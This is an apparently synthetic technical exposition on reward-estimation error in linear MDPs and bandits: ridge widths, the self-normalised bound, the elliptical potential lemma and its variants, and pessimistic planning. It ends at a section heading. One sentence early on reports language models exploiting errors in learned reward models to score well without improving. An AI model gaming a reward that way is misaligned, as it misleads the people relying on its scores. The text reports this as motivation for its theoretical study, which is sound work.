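# Elliptical potential bounds on reward-estimation error in linear MDPs and their use in pessimistic planning

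## Estimating rewards from features: the background

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. In practice, obtaining the rewards is often the expensive part, although textbook accounts mostly assume that the learner sees one after every action. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) gives the example of drug discovery, where generative models propose large sets of candidates and validating them takes costly simulation or experiment. Similarly, language models produce answers easily, but a person has to judge them. A common remedy is to fit a reward model to the labeled cases and use its predictions for the rest.

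Those predictions all contain some error, so a planner that maximises them tends to choose options whose rewards they overestimate. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows this in a simple setting, a single choice among several options, each scored by the average of its past rewards. Each average is correct in expectation, but the choice depends on the same data as the errors, and an option with few trials can have a high average by luck. Suppose that ten options are all worth exactly zero, that every trial adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and that nine options have 100 trials each while the tenth has one. A planner that picks the highest average will choose the tenth option about 44% of the time, and when it does, that option's average is too high by about 0.9 on average.

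The same thing happens with far larger models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that exploit errors in a reward model fitted to human judgements, and so score well without getting better. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) concerns robot control, where planners now directly optimise rewards learned from human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the statistical reason as a shift in distribution. The reward model is fitted to one set of cases, optimisation moves the policy to another, and accuracy on the first does not guarantee accuracy on the second. A planner therefore needs an error bar for each predicted reward, which has a simple formula when the reward model is a linear regression.

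### States, policies and the linear MDP

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the learner observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward with mean r(s,a), and moves to a new state s′ with a probability P(s′|s,a) that depends only on s and a. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value V(s) is the average total reward from following it from s onwards. The action-value Q(s,a) is the average total reward from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards.

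Two common methods keep the total finite. The first ends each episode after H steps, where H is the horizon, so no value exceeds H when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second lets the process run forever and multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. These weights sum to 1/(1−γ), which bounds the value as H does in the first method, so a discount of 0.99 behaves much like a horizon of 100.

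The occupancy of a policy is the distribution of states and actions that it visits. In the discounted case it is

d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

and the value of the policy from its starting distribution equals the average reward under this occupancy, times 1/(1−γ). With a finite horizon there is one occupancy for each step, and the value is the sum of the H average rewards. This way of writing the value shows exactly what a wrong reward model costs. If a planner uses an estimate in place of r, its figure for the value of π is off by the average reward error under the occupancy of π, times 1/(1−γ). An overestimate of 0.05 on every visited pair, at γ = 0.99, inflates the value by 5 on a scale that ends at 100. Errors at pairs that π never visits leave the figure for π untouched.

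When there are many states, no dataset contains all of them, and the learner has to carry information over from one to another. The linear MDP is the standard assumption that makes this possible. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, state it as follows. There is a known feature map φ(s,a), which turns each state and action into a vector of d numbers of length at most 1, and at each step h

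P_h(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμ_h(s′) and r_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ_h.

The learner knows φ but not the reward parameter θ_h, which is a vector of d numbers, or the d measures over next states that make up μ_h. In the discounted version, θ and μ are the same at every step, so they have no subscript.

The model is easy to picture when the features of each state-action pair are non-negative and sum to 1. Each pair's next-state distribution and expected reward are then weighted averages of d basic distributions and d basic rewards, with the features as weights. Zhang and colleagues built test problems of this kind with 48 states, four actions and eight features, so eight numbers determine the expected rewards of all 192 pairs.

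Linear transitions also make planning manageable. The expected value of any function of the next state is linear in φ(s,a), so the action-values of every policy are too. The assumption is strong, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper, and in continuous control problems a feature map that satisfies it exactly is usually unknown. Estimating the reward alone requires only the second of the two equations.

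Tabular MDPs are a special case of linear MDPs in which each state-action pair has its own coordinate, so d is the number of pairs and φ(s,a) is 1 in the coordinate for (s,a) and 0 elsewhere. With these one-hot features, θ is the list of rewards and μ is the table of transition probabilities. Jamieson uses this case in the lecture slides *Linear MDPs and Online RL* to explain the convention that θ has length at most √d. If all d rewards are between 0 and 1, the length of θ is at most √d, and it equals √d when every reward is 1.

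### The ridge estimate and its two errors

Suppose that the learner has n labelled pairs, with features φ₁ to φₙ and observed rewards r₁ to rₙ. Ridge regression chooses the θ that minimises

Σᵢ (φᵢᵀθ − rᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖².

The first part is ordinary least squares. The second is a penalty on the size of the parameter, with a strength λ > 0 that the learner sets. Setting the derivative to zero gives (λI + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ)θ = Σᵢ φᵢrᵢ. The matrix on the left is the Gram matrix Λ, and the estimate is

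θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢrᵢ.

Because λ is positive, Λ always has an inverse, even when some feature directions have no data at all.

To see how wrong θ̂ can be, write each label as its mean plus noise, rᵢ = φᵢᵀθ + ξᵢ, where θ now stands for the true parameter. Since Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ equals Λ − λI, substitution gives

θ̂ − θ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢξᵢ − λΛ⁻¹θ.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) start their analysis in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* from this split. The first term is the error caused by noise in the labels. The second is shrinkage, the error caused by the penalty pulling the estimate towards zero, which would remain even if the labels had no noise. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that a large λ increases the shrinkage, while a small one makes the estimate more sensitive to noise where there is little data.

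### The Gram matrix and the width

Both errors pass through Λ⁻¹, so the size of the error at a given pair depends on how φ(s,a) lies relative to the data. The width measures this:

σ(s,a) = √(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a)).

If the learner fixes its labelled pairs in advance and the noise in each label is independent with standard deviation ν, the noise in the predicted reward has standard deviation at most ν times σ(s,a). The shrinkage is at most √λ‖θ‖ times σ(s,a), so both are bounded by a multiple of the width σ(s,a). If the learner instead picks its data as it goes, the proof needs more care, but a similar bound holds. With high probability, the error is at most α times the width, where the confidence multiplier α is the same at every pair.

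The parameters that remain plausible after the regression form an ellipsoid around θ̂, the set of all θ′ with (θ′ − θ̂)ᵀΛ(θ′ − θ̂) ≤ α². Its axes run along the eigenvectors of Λ, and the half-length of each axis is α divided by the square root of the eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue is λ plus the amount of data in that direction, so the ellipsoid is thin in directions with many labels and long in directions with few. As θ′ ranges over the ellipsoid, the predicted reward φ(s,a)ᵀθ′ ranges over exactly the interval φ(s,a)ᵀθ̂ ± ασ(s,a). When φ(s,a) has length 1, ασ(s,a) is half the length of the ellipsoid's orthogonal projection onto the line spanned by φ(s,a).

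One-hot features make all this familiar. Λ is then diagonal, with λ plus the number of labels for each pair along the diagonal, and the width is

σ(s,a) = 1/√(λ + count).

This is the usual 1/√n rate at which an average converges. For general features, Jin and colleagues (2019) invert the formula and treat 1/σ² as the effective number of samples in the direction of φ(s,a).

A small example with three unit feature directions at right angles to one another, 100 labels and λ = 1 shows the sizes involved.

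| Direction | Labels | True reward | Entry of Λ | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 0.5 | 91 | 0.105 |
| Second | 10 | 0.6 | 11 | 0.302 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The second direction has the highest true reward, but most of the data are about the first. Without label noise, the ridge estimates would be 0.495, 0.545 and 0, falling short of the true rewards by 0.005, 0.055 and 0.2 because of shrinkage alone. Label noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds an error with standard deviation 0.052 in the first direction and 0.144 in the second. The true rewards in these two directions differ by only 0.1, so the estimates will often rank them in the wrong order. The third direction has no labels, so its estimate has no noise and is zero whatever the true reward.

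The gain over a table comes from pairs that mix directions. A pair with no labels of its own and features at (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), halfway between the first and second directions, has width 0.226, an effective sample of about 20. An unlabeled pair halfway between the first and third directions has width 0.711, an effective sample of about 2, because half of its squared length lies in a direction with no data. In a table, both pairs would have width 1.

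The formula for σ does not include the observed rewards, so a learner can calculate how much a label would reduce the width before collecting that label. However, the width does not depend on how surprising the labels are, so it may stay small even when the rewards are not linear in φ and the residuals are large.

### Reward uncertainty and transition uncertainty

A planner has to know the reward for each state-action pair and the transitions that follow it. An unlabelled record, which contains a state, an action and the next state but no reward, is informative only about transitions. The method in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) starts from the fact that, in a linear MDP, uncertainty about the reward depends only on the labelled data, however many unlabelled records there are.

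A partly labelled dataset therefore has two Gram matrices, one summed over the labelled records and one summed over all of them, and every pair has two widths. If 1,000 unlabelled records arrive in the third direction of the example, the width for transitions falls from 1 to 0.032, but the width for rewards stays at 1. The learner can then estimate transitions in that direction well but still has no information about its rewards.

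The multipliers also differ. A reward regression has a fixed target, but a value regression fits the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The learner computes that estimate from the same data, so the target depends on the noise in the data. The 2019 paper by Jin and colleagues handles this dependence by proving a bound that holds for all value functions in a class at once. Ignoring logarithms, the resulting multiplier β for value estimates grows like dH, while α grows like √d when θ has moderate length.

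### Adding the width or subtracting it

How a planner should use the width depends on whether it can collect more data. A learner that is still exploring has reason to add the width to its value estimates. Jin and colleagues (2019) add a bonus of β times the width to each action-value estimate, an approach known as optimism. The bonus leads the learner to visit state-action pairs that look good only because it has little data on them, and each visit adds data and shrinks the width. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of squared widths over all visits by about d times a logarithm.

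Offline reinforcement learning, which works from a fixed dataset, has no such correction. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most real applications are of this kind, because experiments in the live environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly. An overestimate then goes straight into the final policy. The 2020 paper by Jin and colleagues keeps the bonus and flips its sign, so that the planner maximises a cautious figure. This is pessimism. Applied to rewards alone, it replaces the estimate by

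max{φ(s,a)ᵀθ̂ − ασ(s,a), 0},

where 0 is the lowest possible reward. The idea does not depend on linear features. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to a language model that writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score, after subtracting a measure of how uncertain each score is.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) explains why the subtraction helps. A planner that treats its estimates as correct may need data that are informative about every policy, because it might overestimate any one of them. Choosing the policy that does best in the worst plausible world removes that requirement.

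Pessimism can lead a planner to choose a lower reward, as the three directions show. This example uses the noise-free estimates and a multiplier of 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Adding the widths gives scores of 0.599, 0.847 and 1, so an optimistic learner tries the unlabelled third direction first. Subtracting them gives 0.390, 0.244 and, after the cut-off, 0, so the pessimistic planner chooses the first direction. Its reward is 0.1 lower than the second direction's, but the second has only ten labels, so its width is too large for the planner to choose it. With another 18 labels there, the planner would choose the second direction.

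## Linear bandits: the error bound and the elliptical potential lemma

A linear bandit is the one-step case of a linear MDP. In each round, the learner chooses an action from a set that may change between rounds and receives a reward with mean φᵀθ. A news site that picks one article for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks faces roughly this problem. No action affects a later state, so the reward parameter θ is the only unknown. Linear bandits are therefore the easiest setting for proving two facts that the background section stated without proof.

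The error bound, |error| ≤ ασ, concerns noise and holds with high probability. The elliptical potential lemma is a linear algebra result that holds for every sequence of vectors, whether or not the rewards are linear in them. Most proofs in this field use both, so it helps to track which one each step relies on.

### The self-normalised bound

When a learner chooses actions based on earlier rewards, its features depend on earlier noise, so the error bound needs a different proof than it would if the data were fixed in advance. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) note in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* that several earlier authors overlooked this dependence and made mistakes as a result.

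Their own bound on the noise needs two assumptions. The noise ξ_t in each label must be sub-Gaussian with scale ν, given everything that came before it:

E[exp(uξ_t) | past] ≤ exp(u²ν²/2) for every number u.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν satisfies this condition, and so does zero-mean noise confined to an interval of length 2ν. The learner must also choose φ_t before ξ_t occurs, but it can base the choice on all earlier features and rewards. A filtration formalizes this requirement as a growing record of the past that determines φ_t but not yet ξ_t.

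Write Λ_t for the Gram matrix after t labels, so that Λ₀ = λI, and Z_t for the sum φ₁ξ₁ + … + φ_tξ_t. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t at once,

√(Z_tᵀΛ_t⁻¹Z_t) ≤ ν √(log(det Λ_t / λᵈ) + 2 log(1/δ)).

The name "self-normalised" refers to the left-hand side, which measures the noise on a scale set by the same features that went into it.

The proof starts from a fixed vector u and the quantity

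M_t(u) = exp(uᵀZ_t/ν − ½ Σ_{s≤t} (uᵀφ_s)²).

Each new label multiplies M by exp(uᵀφ_t ξ_t/ν − ½(uᵀφ_t)²). The learner chooses φ_t before seeing the label, so the sub-Gaussian condition applies and this factor has mean at most 1 given the past. Since M starts at 1, its mean never exceeds 1.

The vector u that would give the tightest bound depends on Z_t, so nobody can pick it in advance. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues get round this by averaging M_t(u) over all u, weighted by a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance I/λ. The integral has a closed form,

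M_t = √(λᵈ/det Λ_t) · exp(Z_tᵀΛ_t⁻¹Z_t / (2ν²)),

and its mean is still at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms turns this into the bound above.

If the number of labels is fixed in advance, the proof is complete at this point, and *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) states the result for that case. To cover all rounds at once, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues consider the first round, if any, in which the bound fails. The mean of M at that random round is also at most 1, so the probability that the bound ever fails is at most δ. The usual alternative, dividing δ among the rounds, adds an extra logarithm to the bound.

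### From the noise to the multiplier α

The background section split the error of the ridge estimate into noise and shrinkage. In the present notation,

φᵀθ̂ − φᵀθ = φᵀΛ⁻¹Z − λφᵀΛ⁻¹θ.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with Λ⁻¹ defining the inner product, bounds the noise term by σ√(ZᵀΛ⁻¹Z) and the shrinkage term by σλ√(θᵀΛ⁻¹θ). No eigenvalue of Λ is below λ, so √(θᵀΛ⁻¹θ) is at most ‖θ‖/√λ. The learner does not know ‖θ‖, which is why a third assumption is necessary: it must know some number S with ‖θ‖ ≤ S. Together these give

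|φᵀθ̂ − φᵀθ| ≤ ασ, with α = ν √(log(det Λ/λᵈ) + 2 log(1/δ)) + √λ S.

The event on which this bound holds does not depend on φ, so the bound covers every state-action pair simultaneously, including pairs the planner chooses after seeing the data.

The three directions from the background section have 90, 10 and 0 labels, so with λ = 1 the determinant of Λ is 91 × 11 × 1 = 1,001. If ν = 0.1, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, the noise part of α is 0.1 × √(6.91 + 5.99), or about 0.36, and the shrinkage part is 1, so α is about 1.36. Multiplying α by each direction's width gives error bounds of 0.14, 0.41 and 1.36.

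Most of that comes from the penalty, and a smaller λ would tighten the bounds in directions with data. With λ = 0.01, α falls to 0.57 and the three bounds become 0.06, 0.18 and 5.7. The last bound, for the unlabelled direction, is much looser, but a pessimistic planner cuts off the reward in that direction at zero with either λ.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compare their bound with an earlier, far wider one that Dani, Hayes and Kakade published in 2008. For three dimensions and 100 labels at this noise scale, the 2008 multiplier would be about 14.7. A direction with 90 labels would then have an error bound of about 1.5, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

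Covering all pairs and all rounds still makes the multiplier larger. For one pair and one dataset, both fixed in advance, its noise part would be ν√(2 log(2/δ)), which is 0.27 here instead of 0.36. The gap widens with the dimension. With 100 features and 10,000 labels spread evenly over the directions, the self-normalised bound gives a noise part of 21.6ν, compared with 2.7ν for the fixed pair. In general, log(det Λ/λᵈ) is at most d log(1 + n/(dλ)) after n labels, so α grows like √d, up to logarithmic factors.

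### Can the penalty or the noise scale go?

The right-hand side of the self-normalised bound contains λ, so its value depends on the units in which the features are measured. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression*, show that a bound can avoid this dependence when there is a single feature. They prove a bound on the average of Z²/Σφ² that grows like the logarithm of the number of labels, with no penalty and no limit on the size of the features. They also show that with two or more features, no useful bound of this kind exists without further assumptions.

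Limiting the length of the features does not make a penalty-free bound possible, because any finite worst case can be rescaled until every feature has length at most 1 without changing the ratio. Chen and colleagues also show that the problem is essentially equivalent to predicting a sequence almost as well as the best linear rule in hindsight, where rules with very large parameters cause the difficulty. The penalty λ and the norm bound S therefore do more than simplify the 2011 proof. Chen and colleagues do recover a penalty-free bound when the distribution of each new feature, given the past, has bounded density relative to some fixed reference distribution. A learner that picks its next point from a continuous range without randomizing would generally violate that condition.

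Other recent work uses the variance of the noise instead of a sub-Gaussian scale, which can be much larger than the standard deviation when it is based on the range of the rewards. If a reward is 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, its range gives ν = 0.5, while its standard deviation is about 0.1. These Bernstein-type inequalities control exp(uξ) only for limited values of u, so the Gaussian average over all u no longer has a convenient closed form. *A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales* (2024) replaces that step with a PAC-Bayesian inequality, a tool from learning theory that bounds averages over a distribution of parameters. Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub (2025), in *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales*, prove a version for noise between −1 and 1 in which the number of features does not appear. The radius depends instead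 on the information gain, a log-determinant of the observed covariance, so the result also covers infinitely many features. They apply it to logistic regression, where the variance of a yes-or-no outcome changes from point to point.

### The elliptical potential lemma and its proof

The multiplier α grows slowly, so the size of the error depends mainly on the widths. Let σ_t be the width of φ_t just before the learner adds it to the data:

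σ_t² = φ_tᵀΛ_{t−1}⁻¹φ_t.

If all features have length at most 1, then for every λ > 0

Σₜ min(1, σ_t²) ≤ 2 log(det Λ_n/λᵈ) ≤ 2d log(1 + n/(dλ)),

where the sum runs over the first n labels. For λ ≥ 1 no squared width exceeds 1, and the minimum can be dropped. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace the idea back to work on least squares by Lai, Robbins and Wei in 1979.

The proof begins with the determinant. Let v = Λ_{t−1}^(−1/2)φ_t, so that ‖v‖² = σ_t². Then

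Λ_t = Λ_{t−1} + φ_tφ_tᵀ = Λ_{t−1}^(1/2) (I + vvᵀ) Λ_{t−1}^(1/2).

The matrix I + vvᵀ stretches the direction of v by 1 + σ_t² and leaves all perpendicular directions alone, so its determinant is 1 + σ_t². Hence det Λ_t = (1 + σ_t²) det Λ_{t−1}, and repeating this for all n labels gives

log(det Λ_n/λᵈ) = Σₜ log(1 + σ_t²).

This equality is exact and holds for any positive definite starting matrix, not only multiples of the identity. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) gives the argument for this general case.

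The next step uses the inequality min(1, x) ≤ 2 log(1 + x) for x ≥ 0. Between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is concave, equals 0 at x = 0 and reaches about 1.39 at x = 1, so it lies on or above the line y = x. Beyond 1, the left-hand side stays at 1 while the right-hand side keeps growing. Applying the inequality with x = σ_t² and summing over t gives the first half of the lemma.

We now bound the determinant of Λ_n, which is the product of its d eigenvalues. By the AM-GM inequality, this product is at most the average eigenvalue raised to the power d. The eigenvalues sum to the trace of Λ_n, which equals dλ plus the sum of the squared lengths of the features and is therefore at most dλ + n. Hence det Λ_n ≤ (λ + n/d)ᵈ. Dividing by λᵈ and taking the logarithm completes the proof.

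For a fixed α, the volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√(det Λ). A label at a point of width σ_t divides this volume by √(1 + σ_t²), so labels at very uncertain points shrink the ellipsoid quickly. Because the features have bounded length, det Λ grows at most polynomially in n, so a learner cannot keep finding very uncertain points for long.

In the three-direction example, the squared widths within each direction are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The 90 labels in the first direction contribute 5.08 to the sum and the ten in the second contribute 2.93, for a total of about 8.0. The determinant form of the lemma gives a bound of 13.8, and the form with d and n gives about 21. The lemma bounds widths only at the points that enter the sum, so it does not limit the width in the third direction, which is still 1 and would remain 1 after a million more labels in the first direction.

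### Summed widths and the cost of exploring

Errors are proportional to widths rather than to their squares, so applications usually need the plain sum. For λ ≥ 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σₜ σ_t ≤ √(n Σₜ σ_t²) ≤ √(2dn log(1 + n/(dλ))),

which is of order √(dn log n). In the example the widths add up to 22.6, and this bound is 46. The average width over the visited points falls roughly like √(d/n), so a learner that goes on collecting data makes ever smaller errors at the points it actually uses.

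Optimistic learning in a linear bandit follows from this in a few lines. The learner picks the action with the largest φᵀθ̂ + ασ. If the error bound holds, this figure is at least the true reward of the best action, and it exceeds the true reward of the chosen action by at most 2ασ_t. The loss in round t is therefore at most 2ασ_t, and the total loss over n rounds, called the regret, is at most

2α √(2dn log(1 + n/(dλ))),

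with α computed after the last round. The multiplier contributes one factor of √d and the summed widths another, which gives a regret of order d√n up to logarithms. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues obtain the same order for their algorithm OFUL (optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits), and improve the earlier bound of Dani and co-authors by a factor of about √(log n).

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also use the determinant to decide when to act on new data, in a variant that recomputes its choice of parameter only when det Λ has grown by a fixed factor since the last update. In the example the determinant rises from 1 to 1,001, so a learner that waits for it to double would recompute at most nine times in 100 rounds. In general the number of updates grows with the logarithm of n, while the regret bound increases by little more than a constant factor. In one of their simulations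 the variant had similar regret to the full algorithm and used about 350 times less computation.

### From visited points to every point in a pool

A planner may later want to use a point that the learner never visited, and the lemma alone gives no bound for such points. The learner can fix this by choosing which points to label. Suppose it has a pool of candidate points with features of length at most 1, λ ≥ 1, and it always labels the candidate with the largest current width, with repeats allowed.

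Let w_t be the largest squared width in the pool just before label t. Adding data never increases the width of any point, so w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_B, and after B labels every squared width in the pool is at most w_B. The smallest of B numbers is at most their average. The rule labels the widest point each time, so w_t is exactly the term σ_t² in the elliptical potential lemma, and

largest squared width after B labels ≤ (w₁ + … + w_B)/B ≤ 2d log(1 + B/(dλ))/B.

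For a given dimension, the same number of labels is enough whether the pool has a hundred points or a billion. The selection rule does not use the rewards, so the learner can choose all the points before it collects any labels.

The bound on the whole pool relies on the learner labelling the widest point at every step. Under another rule, the average width over the learner's own choices would still fall, but the widest point in the pool could be one it never chose, as in the three-direction example. The bound also relies on the learner being able to label a point more than once. If each point can receive only one label, the bound still covers the unlabelled points, because each was available at every earlier step and was no wider than the point chosen. It need not cover the labelled points. For example, with one-hot features and λ = 1, a point labelled once permanently keeps a squared width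 of 1/2.

The rule cycles through the three directions and gives each 33 or 34 of the 100 labels. The largest width is then 0.17, well below the 0.46 that the bound guarantees. The larger determinant raises α slightly, to 1.41, but the error bound is now about 0.24 in every direction, compared with 1.36 in the worst direction under the old allocation.

This changes what a pessimistic planner chooses. With α = 1.36 and noise-free estimates, the original labels give pessimistic rewards of 0.35, 0.14 and 0, so the planner chooses the first direction. The balanced labels give about 0.25, 0.34 and 0, so it chooses the second direction, which has the highest true reward. More generally, a one-step pessimistic planner that chooses from the pool loses at most 2ασ, where σ is the width of the best point. The chosen point's true reward is at least its pessimistic reward, which is no lower than the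 best point's pessimistic reward, and that is at most 2ασ below the best true reward.

Published versions of the rule tend to use it as a first phase. In *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits*, Gales, Sethuraman and Jun (2022) drop the penalty and start with a small set of well-spread actions. Their algorithm then repeatedly takes the widest action until no squared width exceeds 1, after which it begins to choose optimistically. The set of actions must be fixed and known from the start, but the learner does not need to know S. The same averaging argument works for whole policies in place of single points, with some extra care because a policy controls where it goes only on average.

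### How tight the lemma is

When λ ≥ 1, the factor 2 in the lemma can be reduced to 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44, because x ≤ log(1 + x)/log 2 for x between 0 and 1. The improved bound holds with equality for a single label with σ_t = 1. In the example, the improved bound is 10.0 and the true sum is 8.0.

It is harder to determine whether the bound on summed widths needs its logarithm. The logarithm is unnecessary in the tabular case: when λ ≥ 1, the k-th visit to an entry has width at most 1/√k, so n_i visits to entry i contribute at most 2√n_i, and the total over d entries is at most 2√(dn).

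Li, Wang and Zhou (2019), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, show that general features are different, even in one dimension. They start with λ = 1 and a very short feature, and let the features grow at the rate that keeps every squared width equal to log T/(2T), where T is the number of rounds. The widths add up to √(T log T/2), which matches the upper bound up to a constant. The learner stays uncertain because the features lengthen fast enough to offset the information from earlier rounds.

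The effect emerges slowly. Even after a million rounds, the widths sum to about 2,630 for the sequence that Li and colleagues construct, compared with about 2,000 for a feature whose length is always 1.

A sequence with large widths does not by itself prove that every learner must lose reward. Li and colleagues therefore build bandit problems around their sequence and show that every algorithm has regret of order √(T log T) on some of them, even with two features and two actions per round. This lower bound requires the actions to change over time. In an ordinary bandit with a fixed set of unrelated actions, the best achievable regret has no such logarithmic factor. With up to 2^(d/2) actions per round, their lower bound reaches d√(T log T). OFUL has regret of order d√T log T, so it is within a factor of √(log T) of the best possible on such problems.

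When there are only a few actions per round, OFUL is further from optimal because of its multiplier. Li and colleagues analyse an algorithm that sorts past rounds into groups so that the noise within each group is independent of the features. The simple fixed-data bound then applies, and for N actions the multiplier grows with √(log N) instead of √d. The regret falls to about √(dT log T log N), which matches their lower bound up to iterated logarithms.

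### Widths after the update

Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, prove the lemma without determinants, by following the eigenvalues of Λ. Adding φφᵀ never lowers an eigenvalue. The squared width of φ, measured after the update, is at most the sum over eigenvalues of the increase divided by the new value. Each of these ratios is at most the integral of 1/x from the old eigenvalue to the new one, because 1/x is decreasing. For each eigenvalue, the integrals over all updates add up to the integral from λ to its final value, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the final value to λ. Adding the d logarithms gives log(det Λ_n/λᵈ) again.

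The same argument works for other powers of the matrix. If φᵀΛ⁻ᵖφ replaces the squared width, the curve becomes 1/xᵖ, and for p greater than 1 the area under it stays finite however large the eigenvalue grows. Carpentier and colleagues bound the sum of the square roots of these terms by √(nd/((p−1)λ^(p−1))), with no logarithm. For p below 1, the sum can grow faster than √n. They had no particular application in mind, but suggest that bandits with heavy-tailed or censored rewards might need such sums.

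Measuring the width after the update also gives a bound with constant 1 that holds for any λ > 0 and needs no cut-off. If σ_t² is the squared width before the update, then the squared width afterwards is σ_t²/(1 + σ_t²), which never exceeds log(1 + σ_t²). The squared widths after the updates therefore sum to at most log(det Λ_n/λᵈ). *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) proves this bound and writes the determinant in terms of inner products between data points, so the number of features can be infinite.

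The drawback is that a learner has to choose before it sees the label, so the width before the label is added limits its error. For λ ≥ 1 this makes little difference, because one label at most doubles Λ in any direction, so the width before the label is at most √2 times the width after it. For small λ, the √2 limit no longer holds.

### Small penalties and other starting matrices

A small penalty reduces shrinkage, as the example with λ = 0.01 showed, but it makes the first few widths very large. In that example, the first label in a new direction has a squared width of 100. The 100 squared widths add up to 208, while twice the log-determinant is 32. The lemma still holds because it caps each squared width at 1, which reduces the sum to 9.9.

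The errors in those early rounds do not go away, however, and a proof has to deal with them separately. Gales and colleagues do so by counting. They show that the number of rounds with a squared width above 1 is at most

(2d/log 2) · log(1 + 1/(λ log 2)),

however long the learner goes on. To prove it, they build a Gram matrix from only those rounds. Each one at least doubles the determinant, while the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality keeps the determinant polynomial in their number, so there cannot be many. For three features and λ = 0.01 the limit is 43, and the example has two such rounds.

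Counting also led Gales and colleagues to find a gap in the 2011 regret analysis. One step moves a factor α outside a minimum with 1, which is valid only if α is at least 1. When the noise is small and the learner tunes λ accordingly, the regret bound is missing a term of order dS. They give a noiseless example with d perpendicular actions, where one action has reward S and the others have reward 0. An optimistic learner that is unlucky in breaking ties tries all d − 1 zero-reward actions first and loses S each time. The corrected regret bound is of order νd√n + dS, up to logarithms.

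Instead of counting the large widths, one can try to include them in the sum. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) raises the cut-off on the squared width from 1 to a larger number M and pays a factor of M for it. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, remove the cut-off entirely and pay only an additional term. For any positive definite starting matrix Λ₀ and features of length at most 1, they show that

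Σₜ σ_t² ≤ 2 log(det Λ_n/det Λ₀) + (3/2)(tr Λ₀⁻¹ − tr Λ_n⁻¹),

where tr is the trace.

Their proof handles small and large widths separately. When σ_t² is at most 2, the inequality x ≤ 2 log(1 + x) still applies. For larger values, they use the decrease in the trace of Λ⁻¹. Each label reduces that trace by φᵀΛ⁻²φ/(1 + σ_t²). Because φ has length at most 1, the numerator is at least σ_t⁴, so the reduction is at least two thirds of σ_t² once σ_t² exceeds 2. The trace starts at a finite value and cannot become negative, so the values of σ_t² above 2 sum to at most 3/2 of the initial trace.

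The versions compare as follows on the 100 labels of the example, with λ = 0.01.

| Version | Sum in the example | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Squared widths cut off at 1 | 9.9 | 32 |
| Squared widths after the update | 8.0 | 16 |
| Cut-off raised to M = 100 | 208 | 3,203 |
| No cut-off, extra trace term | 208 | 332 |

The full result of Zhu and colleagues covers sums of σ_t²ᵖ for any p between 0 and 1. The case p = 1/2 bounds the plain sum of widths by

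√(2n log(det Λ_n/det Λ₀)) + 3(tr Λ₀^(−1/2) − tr Λ_n^(−1/2)),

without going through the squares. They also give sequences showing that neither term can shrink by more than a constant factor, apart from a factor of 1/p in the second.

They needed this for Thompson sampling, a method that draws a random parameter from the learner's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that parameter were correct. When the beliefs start from a Gaussian prior, the inverse of the prior covariance serves as the starting matrix Λ₀, so a vague prior corresponds to a Λ₀ close to zero. An earlier bound by Kalkanli and Özgür multiplied the vagueness of the prior by d√n, so its contribution kept growing with n. In the new bound, it appears in a separate term that stays nearly constant as n grows and accounts for the reward lost while first exploring each direction. Zhu and colleagues prove that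 no policy can avoid some loss of this kind.

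## Planning from a fixed dataset: pessimistic value iteration

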